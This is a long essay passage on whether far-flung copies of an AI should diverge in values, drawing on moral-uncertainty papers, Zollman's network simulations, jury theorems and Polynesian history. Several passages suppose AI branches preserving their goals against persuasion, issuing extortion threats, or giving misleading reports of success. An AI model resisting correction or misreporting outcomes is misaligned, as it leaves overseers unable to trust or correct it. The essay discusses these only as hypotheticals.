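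Drift might occasionally lead to a good view that the founders had wrongly dismissed. Abolitionism once seemed eccentric in societies that kept slaves, but it is a better example of reflective change than of drift, because abolitionists gave arguments that other people could examine and accept. A branch that came to value ore because it had spent ten thousand years mining would have no such argument.

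Reflective change can also cause problems, because branches that reflect separately may reach different conclusions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this is likely if there are no moral facts independent of what anyone prefers. Even two branches that both decided to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If the best experiences are far better than the rest, each branch might think the other had wasted nearly all its resources. Even so, the founders might have endorsed both processes of reflection, and for them the result would be a wider spread of credible views.

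### Dividing regions by credence

Founders who want a portfolio of moral views still have to decide how much to give each one. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a rule they call Proportionality, under which someone with 60% credence in a moral theory spends 60% of her resources as that theory recommends. They note that some philanthropists already divide billions of dollars in roughly this way. In the example of the 100 regions, Proportionality gives A 60 regions and B 40. This division is worth 52 if value is linear, well below the 60 from backing A alone. If value grows with the square root of the number of regions, it is worth 7.2, very close to the best possible. If value grows with the logarithm, it is the best possible division.

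The most popular rival rule is to maximize *expected choice-worthiness*, which is the average strength of the reasons for an option across moral theories, with each theory weighted by one's credence in it. The calculations for A and B used this rule.

Proportionality can go badly wrong when the views work against each other. In one of the paper's examples, Jane is torn between a theory on which she should help to create as many happy people as possible and a theory on which creating people is wrong. If she gives half of her savings to a fertility program and half to a contraception program, one leads to an extra birth and the other prevents one. The two effects cancel out, so she has spent all her savings and achieved nothing of value on either theory. On both theories, it would be better to spend the money on mosquito nets to protect children from malaria.

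Kaczmarek and colleagues would have Jane imagine a representative for each theory and ask what the two would agree to if they could bargain. The representatives would choose the nets. Without a bargain, each would keep funding her own program whatever the other did.

Suppose half of an AI's branches want to fill empty star systems with inhabitants, and the other half want to keep them wild. If the second group spends its resources stopping the first, both may end up with less than if they had agreed in advance which systems to settle. Assigning regions in proportion to credence in each view prevents this conflict only if each branch stays within its own region. It also can't settle an indivisible choice, such as whether to launch any probes at all.

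Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, briefly suggest hedging before launch. Their paper is about whether alien civilizations might have gathered resources and then gone dormant until the universe is colder, when the same energy would allow far more computation. They remark that even a civilization with convincing reasons for its values might regard them as only probably right. If it couldn't renegotiate its plan for expansion once underway, it might make sure the plan left room for other theories of value, especially those easy to accommodate. They add that the plan could also leave room for the goals of aliens it met later.

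They don't calculate how much room to leave, but their point about easy accommodation matters. The even split sacrificed a lot in the linear example because A and B wanted the same regions for incompatible purposes. If B could be satisfied with a single region, the founders could protect themselves against being wrong about A by sacrificing 1%.

### Moral trade

Agents with different moral views can sometimes find such arrangements for themselves. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because the parties' moral views differ. In Ord's example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian, a small sacrifice for him, and in return Victoria starts giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither has changed the other's mind, but both think the exchange makes the world better.

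The gains could be far larger in space. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, one group would be satisfied with a happy, familiar sort of society, and another wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way and gets nearly everything it wants, while the second takes all the other galaxies and so gives up only one out of 20 billion. An even split would have given the first group many galaxies it had little use for and left the second with only half of what it wanted.

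A trade has to leave each party better off by its own values. Sometimes no simple exchange does this. Two people might achieve much more by working together on one project, but each might prefer working alone on her own project to joining the other's. Ord suggests that they could toss a coin to decide which project to share, or that the person whose project they choose could donate to the other's cause. Branches could also use these methods if both sides would accept the result.

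Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul is really avoiding meat and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Friends can ask each other once a year, and contracts can impose penalties. The Proxima branch would have to rely on Tau Ceti's own reports, which would be more than a decade old. It would be even harder for Proxima to know what Tau Ceti would have done without the deal, especially if their minds had diverged. Ord expects this second problem to get worse over longer periods, because even the parties can't be sure what they would otherwise have done.

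The most valuable trades may therefore have to happen before launch, while the groups can still inspect each other. The trade that gives one group the Milky Way and the other group the remaining galaxies is especially suitable, because each group then stays in its own territory and has nothing more to deliver.

Bargaining also gives each side a reason to make threats. One branch could demand resources from another by threatening to create what the other finds most terrible. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that carrying out some of these threats could make the future worse than nothing. Identical branches would have no reason to threaten one another in this way, because each would also hate the outcome it was threatening to create.

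### How many different views would be best

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates how much diversity would be best among the people who hold power after a rapid advance in AI. Its estimate is about 10,000 to a million powerholders, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do. The estimate comes from several simple models that all assume value is linear.

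The main model, which its author credits to MacAskill, has three kinds of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, which the model assumes is the correct goal. *Rivals* also want vast resources, but for incompatible purposes. *Easygoers* care mostly about the Milky Way and will sell their claims to distant galaxies. Bodhisattvas and rivals buy those galaxies, so if there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its potential value.

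The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. If there are very few powerholders, they will probably all be easygoers, and hardly anyone will use the distant galaxies well. Adding powerholders raises the chance of including a bodhisattva. Once there are enough to include many of both rare types, adding more doesn't change the expected share. In a second version of the model, a single *destroyer* ruins everything.

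| Powerholders | Expected share of potential value with no destroyers | With one destroyer per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

The real rates are very uncertain. Forethought roughly estimates that between one person in four and one in a million is a bodhisattva, and guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. On that basis, adding powerholders helps only up to about 10,000. The best number is somewhere in the middle, as with Ord's settlements, where backups help until there are too many chances of starting a disaster that spreads.

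A destroyer might want to waste space resources in a race to expand, or might trigger vacuum decay after a failed attempt at extortion. Forethought thinks a single actor is unlikely to be able to do so much damage. It considers this most plausible if the powerholders are scattered across space and the destroyer acts in secret, which is the situation of distant branches. It expects the other powerholders to guard against this by demanding verifiable commitments before anyone leaves the Solar System.

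Another model covers public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. Suppose each powerholder values a unit of spending on her own favorite project at 1 and a unit spent on a shared moral cause at m. If N people each move one unit to the shared cause, each gives up 1 and gains N × m. This deal is worthwhile if N is at least 1/m, so if m is one-thousandth, it takes 1,000 people. Forethought guesses that m is between one-millionth and 1, so adding people could keep improving the prospects of a deal until there are about a million. The deal requires many people to coordinate, which would be very difficult for branches that had already left.

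Diversity might also improve the powerholders' thinking. A lone ruler surrounded by flatterers might never hear a serious objection. Forethought thinks tens or hundreds of powerholders would be enough to get most of the benefit of having equals who disagree. Rare moral views might also need a powerful supporter to develop them, so adding powerholders could be useful up to about 10,000 people. Beyond that, the group would probably include somebody willing to have AIs explore every moral view, including ones nobody holds. These benefits require the powerholders to talk to one another.

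The author expects the best amount of diversity to be higher than the models suggest, because they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. The case for diversity is probably also stronger if the correct moral view has diminishing returns. But a small group that took power would probably have similar backgrounds, so it would be less diverse than its size suggests.

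That last problem is much worse for copies. A million faithful branches of one AI would have only as much moral diversity as a single powerholder. If they diverged only after launch, they would also miss the auction and much of the trade that make diversity valuable in the model. For example, a bodhisattva branch might control one star system instead of buying billions of galaxies that nobody else wanted. Forethought's argument therefore supports including many people's values in the plan before expansion much more strongly than it supports letting copies change afterward.

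### Diversity as good in itself

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) thinks diversity is valuable for its own sake, not only for what it can prevent or produce. He asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect, and to consider what they would hope exists there. He expects them to prefer life to bare rock, forests and reefs to nothing but microbes, and inhabitants who disagree about art, ideas and ethics to inhabitants who all think alike. He admits that this isn't an argument, only a vivid description of something he hopes readers already believe.

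Schwitzgebel includes ethics for two reasons. Moral questions often have no single best answer, so there may be nothing for everyone to agree on. And people's moral values are hard to separate from the rest of their lives. A farmer and a civil rights lawyer will care about different things, and he sees no point in sorting out which of their values may vary. But he would exclude Nazis, and he hopes the planet's inhabitants won't disagree to the point of genocide.

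One reader objected that moral correctness should come first. If there is a right answer about whether to divert a runaway trolley, it seems odd to hope that some people will get it wrong for the sake of variety. This objection is strongest where a mistake would cause great harm. Schwitzgebel's position is easier to accept where several answers are reasonable or the question is how to live well.

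If diversity is valuable in itself, it could make a spread of values the better choice even without diminishing returns. In the linear example, giving everything to A was worth 60 and an even split was worth 50. The founders should prefer the split if they value the mixture itself at more than ten regions.

But they could get much of this value without letting the branches diverge. Schwitzgebel hopes for disagreement among the inhabitants of one planet. If every star system imposed a different creed on its inhabitants, the galaxy would have a great variety of values, but no planet in it would have the disagreement he hopes for. A million branches with the same final values could produce that disagreement on every planet, if those values included a wish to let inhabitants live and think in different ways.

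## Models of inquiry: whether separated branches learn more about ethics

Even if diversity has no value in itself, it might help a civilization find out what is valuable. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He wanted society to allow "experiments of living", as long as they didn't injure others, so that people could learn how good a way of life is by trying it. Richard Lee's *Experiments in Living* (2003) connects this proposal with Mill's belief that a society ruled by custom lacks the main source of progress.

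According to Crooked Timber's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reads Mill's life as one of these experiments. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about. He realized he wouldn't, and became depressed. He recovered partly by reading poetry, and decided that his education had neglected the feelings.

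The philosopher Ryan Muldoon argues that larger experiments can also test the rules by which people live together. A branch would be an experiment of this size. But Mill's experimenters decide for themselves what to try, while a branch would decide for everyone in its star system. Anyone who disliked the result would have to travel for years to leave.

C. Thi Nguyen and Olivia Bailey's *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"* (2025) gives a more recent case for moral diversity. People who agree on a goal often divide the work. Nguyen and Bailey claim that it can also be good for people to disagree about the goal, as when one teacher wants to punish a student for plagiarism and another wants to give him a second chance. One of their arguments comes from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. If every scientist worked on the theory with the most evidence behind it,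 nobody would pursue the less likely ones. A society in which everyone acted on the most plausible moral view would have the same problem.

*The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* summarizes the view that most unusual moral visions will be mistaken, but a few may turn out to be real advances. The paper is an outline that surveys arguments that might work, and it doesn't claim to offer a conclusive one.

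Branches can learn about ethics in this way only if they try different things, hear about one another's results, can tell which changes are improvements, and are free to adopt them. Suppose the Proxima branch lets its inhabitants govern themselves, the Tau Ceti branch keeps its inhabitants comfortable and confined, and Proxima's inhabitants do much better. Even if Tau Ceti receives the report and understands why Proxima's result is better, it might go on confining everyone if it was built to protect its original goals.

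Divergence in values helps only with the first of these conditions, and may not be necessary even for that. The founders could give every branch the same final values and assign each a different way of life to test. Nguyen and Bailey suggest a reason this might work less well. They think people fail to notice some reasons because of their moral temperament. Someone angry about an injustice readily notices what the victims are owed and tends to overlook grounds for forgiveness, while a very forgiving person does the opposite. A branch that tested a moral view without believing it might likewise miss things a believer would notice.

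### Zollman's simulations

More contact between branches would give each one more evidence, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that more contact doesn't always help a group learn. His paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) begins with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, and a new treatment that might be better or worse than the usual one. Each researcher uses whichever treatment she thinks is better. Doctors already know how well the usual treatment works, so only the researchers who use the new one learn anything about it.

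The new treatment is in fact better, but only C and D try it, and both get disappointing results. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment were better and a 60% chance if it were worse. The table shows how confident each researcher is that the new treatment is better.

| Researcher | At the start | After her own result only | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
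| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If the researchers share their results, all four become less than 50% confident in the new treatment and abandon it permanently, even though it is better. The chance of two such unlucky results is 16%. If D hadn't heard about C's result, she would have tried the new treatment again and might have discovered the mistake.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in a new method that is better than the old one. In every round she uses the method she favors, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she can see. A run fails if everyone goes back to the old method, because nobody then learns anything more about the new one. It succeeds if everyone becomes more than 99.99%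 sure that the new method is better.

He compared three arrangements, running each 10,000 times for groups of different sizes. In the *cycle*, the researchers form a ring and each sees only her two neighbors' results. The *wheel* adds a link between one member of the ring and everybody else. In the *complete network*, everyone sees everyone's results. Researchers in the cycle found the truth most often but took the longest, while those in the complete network were the fastest but found it least often.

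Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks of six succeeded between about 80% and 90% of the time, and those with fewer links generally did better. In four of the five most reliable, removing any link would have split the group in two. The most reliable networks tended to be slow, and a small gain in accuracy sometimes took many more rounds.

Fewer links help because one researcher's unlucky results reach fewer of the others. After a disappointing round, about four times as many researchers changed methods in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. When only one researcher was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

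Zollman's second paper on the subject, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), opens with the history of stomach ulcers. A large study in the 1950s failed to find bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right. If a few researchers had kept working on the idea, patients might have had a cure decades earlier.

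The second paper also found that researchers with very strong opinions can preserve a minority idea, since a few bad results won't change their minds. But the extracts in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* show that when strong opinions are combined with limited communication, disagreement becomes too stable and the group does worse than it would with either one alone. This is discouraging for distant branches, because they would have little contact and an AI's reasons to preserve its goals could make it very hard to persuade. They might still disagree long after the evidence should have settled the question.

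### When less contact helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), reran Zollman's model with a wider range of parameter values. In Zollman's simulations, each researcher made 1,000 trials per round, and the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Because the difference is so small, the new method succeeds in fewer than half of its 1,000 trials in about 46% of rounds. If its true success rate were 53%, this would happen in only about 3% of rounds.

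In these models, the advantage of limited communication shrinks quickly as the question becomes easier. When the new method succeeded 51% of the time, groups of six in a cycle, where each researcher shares results with two neighbors, were right about two percentage points more often than groups in a complete network, where everyone shares with everyone. At 53% or more, the difference was practically zero. It was also smaller when researchers ran more trials per round. With Zollman's original numbers, groups of 100 always found the truth in a cycle and found it 99.12% of the time in a complete network, but they took an average of 1,977 rounds in the cycle and 20 in the complete network.

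Other changes to the model can favor more contact. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a version by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the method they don't favor. If they do this often enough, the complete network outperforms the cycle. The complete network also does better in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some researchers care only about spreading their own view. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing contact is poor advice, because a community can do as well or better by gathering more data or by testing ideas it doesn't currently favor. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), Zollman later used two other models and found that more contact can help a group reach both agreement and the truth, though not always.

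Rosenstock and colleagues treat slowness as a serious problem, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) likewise points out that ways of preserving disagreement do harm when they delay agreement on a successful theory. But branches with billions of years ahead of them could wait. If each round took ten years, the complete network of 100 would finish in 200 years and the cycle in nearly 20,000. That is about 0.0004% of the 5 billion years a star like the Sun has left, far less than the 0.88 percentage points of reliability that the cycle gains. If the question were how to treat inhabitants, though, a slow answer would mean thousands of years of mistreatment.

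This is not enough to justify divergence, because founders who could order their branches to keep testing unpopular moral views would get the variety they needed without changing anyone's final values. Kummerfeld and Zollman's result suggests that these branches should then share everything they learned. Divergence would be useful mainly if the founders didn't trust the branches to follow such an order, or if Nguyen and Bailey are right that only real believers can explore a view properly.

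Nobody knows whether moral questions resemble the difficult cases in which limited contact helps. Some moral mistakes, such as slavery, seem easy to recognize once people take the victims seriously. Other moral questions might be as hard to settle as telling a 50% chance from a 50.1% chance. For example, two branches might disagree about whether a billion very happy inhabitants are better than two billion slightly less happy ones.

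### What distance would do

Interstellar delay differs from the missing links in Zollman's networks. In a ring of six researchers, some results never reach those on the other side. Branches that broadcast their results would all eventually hear from each other, but each could do more work before the others' results arrived.

In the example of the four researchers, suppose C's result takes an extra round to reach D. After her own bad result, D is still 56% confident, so she tries the new treatment again. This result has a 60% chance of being good, which would bring her back to 66%. C's bad result would then lower her to 56%, and she would carry on. The delay keeps the better treatment in use for at least another round in 60% of the cases where both first results were bad. D still gets all the evidence eventually, so a short delay can preserve disagreement without making it permanent.

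How much a communication delay isolates branches depends on how long their inquiries take. News from Tau Ceti takes about a decade to reach Proxima. In that time, a fast AI at Proxima could reach a firm conclusion about an argument without hearing any objection from Tau Ceti. But an experiment in living takes as long as the inhabitants' lives. If they live for 80 years, the branch at Tau Ceti will learn about Proxima's experiment while the first generation is still alive. A branch 100,000 light-years away would learn about it 1,250 lifetimes later.

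The advantage Zollman found disappears if contact ends for good. He recommends limiting communication only as long as the network stays connected. Suppose each of ten branches has a 70% chance of finding the right answer to a moral question on its own. The chance that at least one finds it is over 99.999%. But if the branches can no longer communicate, an average of three will stay wrong forever, even if another branch has an argument that would convince them at once.

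Distrust could separate branches within the Milky Way, even though the expansion of the universe won't. A branch that feared hostile messages might refuse to listen to arguments from any branch whose values seemed to have changed. This would protect it from corruption but also prevent it from learning from the branches that had explored the most.

### Many judges with the same upbringing

The founders might hope to learn something from how many branches agree, instead of waiting for one branch to persuade the others. The classic argument for trusting a majority is the *jury theorem* of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. It assumes that judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than any one judge, and adding enough judges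 brings the majority's chance as close to 100% as you like.

With 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives the chance that the majority is right, which is about 75%. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, that chance would be about 25%, and adding judges would lower it further.

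Copies of one AI would not be independent, because they would begin with the same assumptions and habits of thought. Today's language models also tend to make the same mistakes. A standard measure of this effect uses the correlation ρ between any two judges' answers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. The average of n equally correlated answers is only as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 11 judges with a correlation of 0.5, that is 11/6, or about two independent answers.

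| Judges, each right 60% of the time | Chance that an independent majority is right | Equivalent number of independent judges if ρ = 0.1 | The same if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 75% | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 98% | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 10 | 2.0 |

However many judges there are, if their judgments have a correlation of ρ, they provide no more evidence than 1/ρ independent judges would. A million branches with a correlation of 0.5 would provide about as much evidence as two independent minds.

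A vote can be even less informative than this suggests. Suppose the founders taught every branch the same answer, which had a 60% chance of being right. Each branch has a 71% chance of accepting it without question, and otherwise works out its own answer, also with a 60% chance of being right. Any two branches' answers then have a correlation of about 0.5, and a majority vote of 11 branches is right about 60% of the time, practically no better than a single branch.

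Divergence could make the branches' votes more independent, but it might also make each branch less reliable. If 11 branches became fully independent and each one's chance of being right fell from 60% to 55%, the majority would be right about 63% of the time, a small improvement. If each one's chance fell to 45%, the majority would be right only about 37% of the time, and the founders would have done better to keep the branches alike.

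Agreement between branches would be most informative if they had become very different for unrelated reasons. Suppose the Tau Ceti branch has come to value ore and a third branch solitude, and both still conclude that inhabitants should be free to leave. Their agreement is better evidence for that conclusion than agreement between two faithful copies, because it is less likely to come from an assumption they inherited. It would be weaker evidence if both branches reached the conclusion only because guarding unwilling inhabitants takes many resources.

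### Whether careful reflection converges

The jury theorem assumes that the question has a right answer and that all the judges are trying to answer the same question. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses whether this is true of ethics. It argues that people who reflected under good conditions would be unlikely to arrive at the same moral view and be motivated to act on it.

People with very different ideas of a good life already agree on a great deal. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, for example, because they are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement may not survive once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more directly. If one branch designed lives to contain as much pleasure as possible, its inhabitants might end up in an unchanging state of bliss, with hardly any desires. A branch that wanted its inhabitants to satisfy as many desires as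 possible would regard these lives as nearly worthless.

People may also agree because they have barely begun to reflect. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 meters in any direction will still be close together. If they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart. Copies of one AI would start with exactly the same values, but they would reflect so much that slight differences in their reasoning could still lead them to disagree.

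Forethought questions whether moral progress shows that reflection leads people toward the truth, because people with modern values will naturally think that the history that produced those values moved in the right direction. If China had industrialized first, today's values might be less individualistic, and people might feel just as sure that those values represented progress. Pressure can also produce agreement without reflection. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

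Much past progress also happened because people protested against practices that made them suffer. Animals on factory farms can't protest, and a branch could design digital minds that happily accepted servitude. The branch would truthfully report that no one protested, and other branches might take this as proof that the experiment had worked.

How much branches could learn from each other depends partly on whether moral realism is true. If it is, disagreements between branches might be temporary, and one branch's discovery would be valid for all. Contact would speed up learning, but each branch might eventually find the answer alone.

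Even then, the other branches might not adopt it. Forethought thinks the correct moral view would probably strike most people as strange, and compares explaining it to telling a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE about the importance of online privacy. Someone might also accept a moral claim but not want to act on it. If believing a moral claim always made people want to act on it, they might avoid learning claims that would require sacrifices. A branch that suspected Proxima had discovered such a claim could decide not to read the message.

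Forethought points out that if there are no moral facts independent of what anyone prefers, people could converge only if they agreed on how to reflect as well as on what they value. They could differ on how much to trust intuition compared with a simple theory, what to do when two of their values conflict, and how far they are willing to move from their original views. Two branches that made these choices differently could end up with different values even if neither made a mistake of fact or logic.

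Forethought considers three possibilities: beings with different preferences may hardly converge at all; humans may generally converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs; or a large share of humans, aliens and AIs may all converge. Forethought finds the second possibility less plausible than many people assume, because if the best future is a very narrow target, a shared human background isn't enough to lead everyone to it. Something about the world itself would have to draw different minds to the same view, and it would presumably draw aliens too. By the same reasoning, a common origin would not be enough to make an AI's branches converge on the same view.

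If reflection doesn't converge, a branch could still find facts, spot contradictions and invent new ways of life, but it couldn't discover that its values are the right ones for others to hold. Proxima might find, for example, that people who choose their own work are happier than people whose work is chosen for them. Any branch that cares about happiness could use this finding, even if it disagreed with Proxima about everything else.

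An AI might be able to make many of these discoveries without sending anyone away. Forethought expects that advanced AI would let each person run billions of simulated reflections with different starting points and methods. Founders could do this before launch and compare the results immediately. The simulations might all share a flaw in the AI that ran them, but the branches might share it too. Simulations would be a poorer substitute for experiments in living, because simulating a whole society in detail could create minds that suffer when an experiment goes wrong.

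### Judging by changed standards

A branch whose values have changed may also judge evidence by different standards. The researchers in Zollman's model all want patients to recover, so they agree on what counts as a success, but branches might not. If Tau Ceti has come to value ore for its own sake, it might report that its new way of organizing society works ten times as well as the old one, meaning that the mines produce ten times as much. Proxima would learn nothing about ethics from this, and would be badly misled if it assumed that Tau Ceti still meant what the founders had meant by "works".

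Proxima could ask for records and judge them for itself, but Tau Ceti would have decided what to record and might never have measured whether its inhabitants were lonely. Nguyen and Bailey's point about temperament also applies here, since even an honest reporter can miss something important. An unchanged copy of the founders' AI could watch the experiment instead, but it would look only for what the founders already considered important.

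Branches can share arguments more easily than verdicts. If the Proxima branch changed its values because of an argument, it could send that argument to another branch, which could check each step by its own standards.

Branches also don't have to agree about everything to learn from one another. In *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* (1992), the philosopher Amélie Rorty argues that people with different values can cooperate well without agreeing on how to interpret or justify their common principles. She also warns that unchecked diversity can lead to chaos and conflict. Two branches that disagreed about why freedom matters could still share what they had learned about which institutions protect it.

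Some experiments also fail by the standards of the people who conduct them. Mill's upbringing was supposed to show how to be happy, but it made him miserable, and he didn't need a new theory of value to see that something had gone wrong. A branch that had stopped caring about its inhabitants could report success even as its habitats emptied, whereas one that still cared about them while trying a new way of life could notice such a failure and warn the other branches.

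## Historical evidence: societies that separated and changed

People have sometimes settled islands and then lost touch with those they left behind. The two groups started with much the same customs and beliefs, and their descendants sometimes ended up with very different ones. This is the closest thing anyone has observed to distant AI copies developing apart.

### Human sacrifice among the Austronesian peoples

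The ancestors of the Austronesian peoples probably came from Taiwan. They spread by sea west to Madagascar and east to Easter Island. *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), by Joseph Watts and colleagues, compared 93 Austronesian cultures as they were before colonization and the major world religions changed them. People in 40 of these cultures practiced ritual killing. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Dark Side of Religion* (2016), the victims were typically slaves or others of low status, and priests or chiefs usually instigated the killings.

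Quartz's *Was a modern, unjust society built on the bones of human sacrifice?* describes how the researchers sorted the cultures into three levels of social hierarchy.

| Level of hierarchy | Cultures | Number with human sacrifice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian: people did not inherit wealth or status | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Moderate: people inherited some differences | 46 | 17 | 37% |
| High: people had little chance of changing their rank | 27 | 18 | 67% |

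Societies with the same final values can have different customs. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Sacrifices May Lie Behind the Rise of Ancient Social Status* lists bringing rain and ensuring good crops among people's reasons for human sacrifice. The people of two islands might value human life equally and disagree only about whether a god would send rain in return for a death. Someone who only counted sacrifices couldn't tell whether the islanders differed in values or in beliefs, and the observer at Proxima who hears that Tau Ceti has drained an ocean has the same difficulty.

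The percentages also don't show whether sacrifice strengthened hierarchy or hierarchy led to sacrifice. And two cultures that inherited a custom from the same ancestors are one case counted twice. To deal with these problems, Watts and colleagues used a family tree of Austronesian languages as a guide to when the cultures separated. A statistical model then estimated how often cultures gained or lost each trait along the tree, and whether having one trait changed the chance of gaining or losing the other. Because nobody knows the exact tree, they used a sample of 4,200 possible ones.

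They concluded that human sacrifice made existing hierarchies more stable and encouraged a shift to strictly inherited classes. It seems to have mattered little when egalitarian societies first became unequal. Watts told Smithsonian magazine that rulers need some power before they can use sacrifice to keep it.

If this is right, some changes in a society are much easier to make than to undo. Suppose an equal society has a 10% chance of becoming hierarchical each century, and a hierarchical one has a 10% chance of becoming equal again. In the long run, about half of all societies will be hierarchical. If sacrifice cuts the chance of returning to equality to 2%, the share rises to 83%. Value drift of this kind would tend to go one way, unlike a random walk. A branch could get stuck in the same way if a change in its values gave more power to the AIs that benefited from the change.

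The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. In *reversible chain[saw] massacre* (2016), the statistician who blogs as Xi'an examined the paper's Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. He reported a factor of 3.78 in favor of a link between sacrifice and hierarchy, which he called "not overwhelming". He also doubted that models this simple could establish such a large claim about societies we know little about. Mark Pagel, an evolutionary biologist who wasn't involved in the study, also thought the effects were not very strong, but said they were consistent.

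Other critics questioned the interpretation. In *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society*, Safranski quotes Peter Turchin, who studies how societies evolve. Turchin objected that the researchers hadn't tested their hypothesis against a rival one and that their sample contained no truly large societies. He thinks that war made societies large and hierarchical, and that their leaders then abused their power. On his account, human sacrifice undermined cooperation and made early states less stable, so larger societies eventually abandoned it. Safranski replied that the Aztecs, who numbered at least five million, were still sacrificing people when the Spanish conquered them. In Scientific American's *How Human Sacrifice Propped Up the Social Order*, the anthropologist Michael Winkelman suspected that the study had really measured socially approved killing in general.

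A later study by some of the same researchers, *Coevolution of religious and political authority in Austronesian societies* (Sheehan, Watts and colleagues, 2022), examined 97 societies and found no such clear direction of cause. The researchers rated political and religious authority on four-point scales, because earlier methods had lost information by allowing only two values for each trait. They were 97% certain that more political authority led to more religious authority, and 94% certain of the reverse. They found no clear evidence that either came first, and a third factor might have caused both.

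Some differences between islands may also date from the start of the expansion. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* suggests that most Austronesian types of social organization were present from the beginning, and that different types came to dominate different regions. Two islands could then differ because their first settlers differed, even if neither society had changed much since. Exact copies of an AI would not have this source of divergence unless values at home changed between launches.

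### The Moriori and the law against killing

The Chatham Islands lie 767 kilometers southeast of mainland New Zealand. Their indigenous people, the Moriori, share Polynesian ancestry with the Māori. Davis and Solomon write in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, that the Moriori arrived from New Zealand in about 1500. Te Ara's *Origins of the Moriori people* (2009) puts the settlement in the 1400s and adds that some settlers may have come directly from East Polynesia.

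The islands were too cold for many of the crops Polynesians grew elsewhere, so the Moriori lived mostly on seals, fish and seabirds. Their population peaked at about 2,000. They chose chiefs for skill at tasks such as fishing, and their society was more equal than most in Polynesia.

According to Moriori tradition, the early tribes fought each other until a chief named Nunuku-whenua forbade murder and the eating of human flesh, and cursed anyone who disobeyed. The Moriori kept Nunuku's Law until 1835. Davis and Solomon describe 600 years of peace, but this doesn't fit their own date for the settlement. If the Moriori arrived in the 1400s or around 1500, the peace can't have lasted much more than 400 years and may have lasted only about 300.

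Nunuku's Law looks more like reflective change than drift, because people who had lived through a war heard a reason to stop killing one another and accepted it. They still quarrelled, but Virtual New Zealand describes a custom of ritual fighting that led to reconciliation instead of death. The law was successful as an experiment in living, although the Moriori had no outside enemies to test it.

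That changed when European ships began to visit. In 1791 the crew of a British ship shot a Moriori man who was defending his fishing nets. The elders decided that their own people were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting future visitors. Sealers arrived in the early 1800s, destroyed the seal colony and brought new diseases. Some sealing crews included Māori, who carried news of the islands back to New Zealand.

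In 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, came to the Chathams on a crowded European ship. Many were weak from the voyage, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. When the newcomers turned hostile, 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's Law was a sacred agreement with their gods, and the Moriori did not fight.

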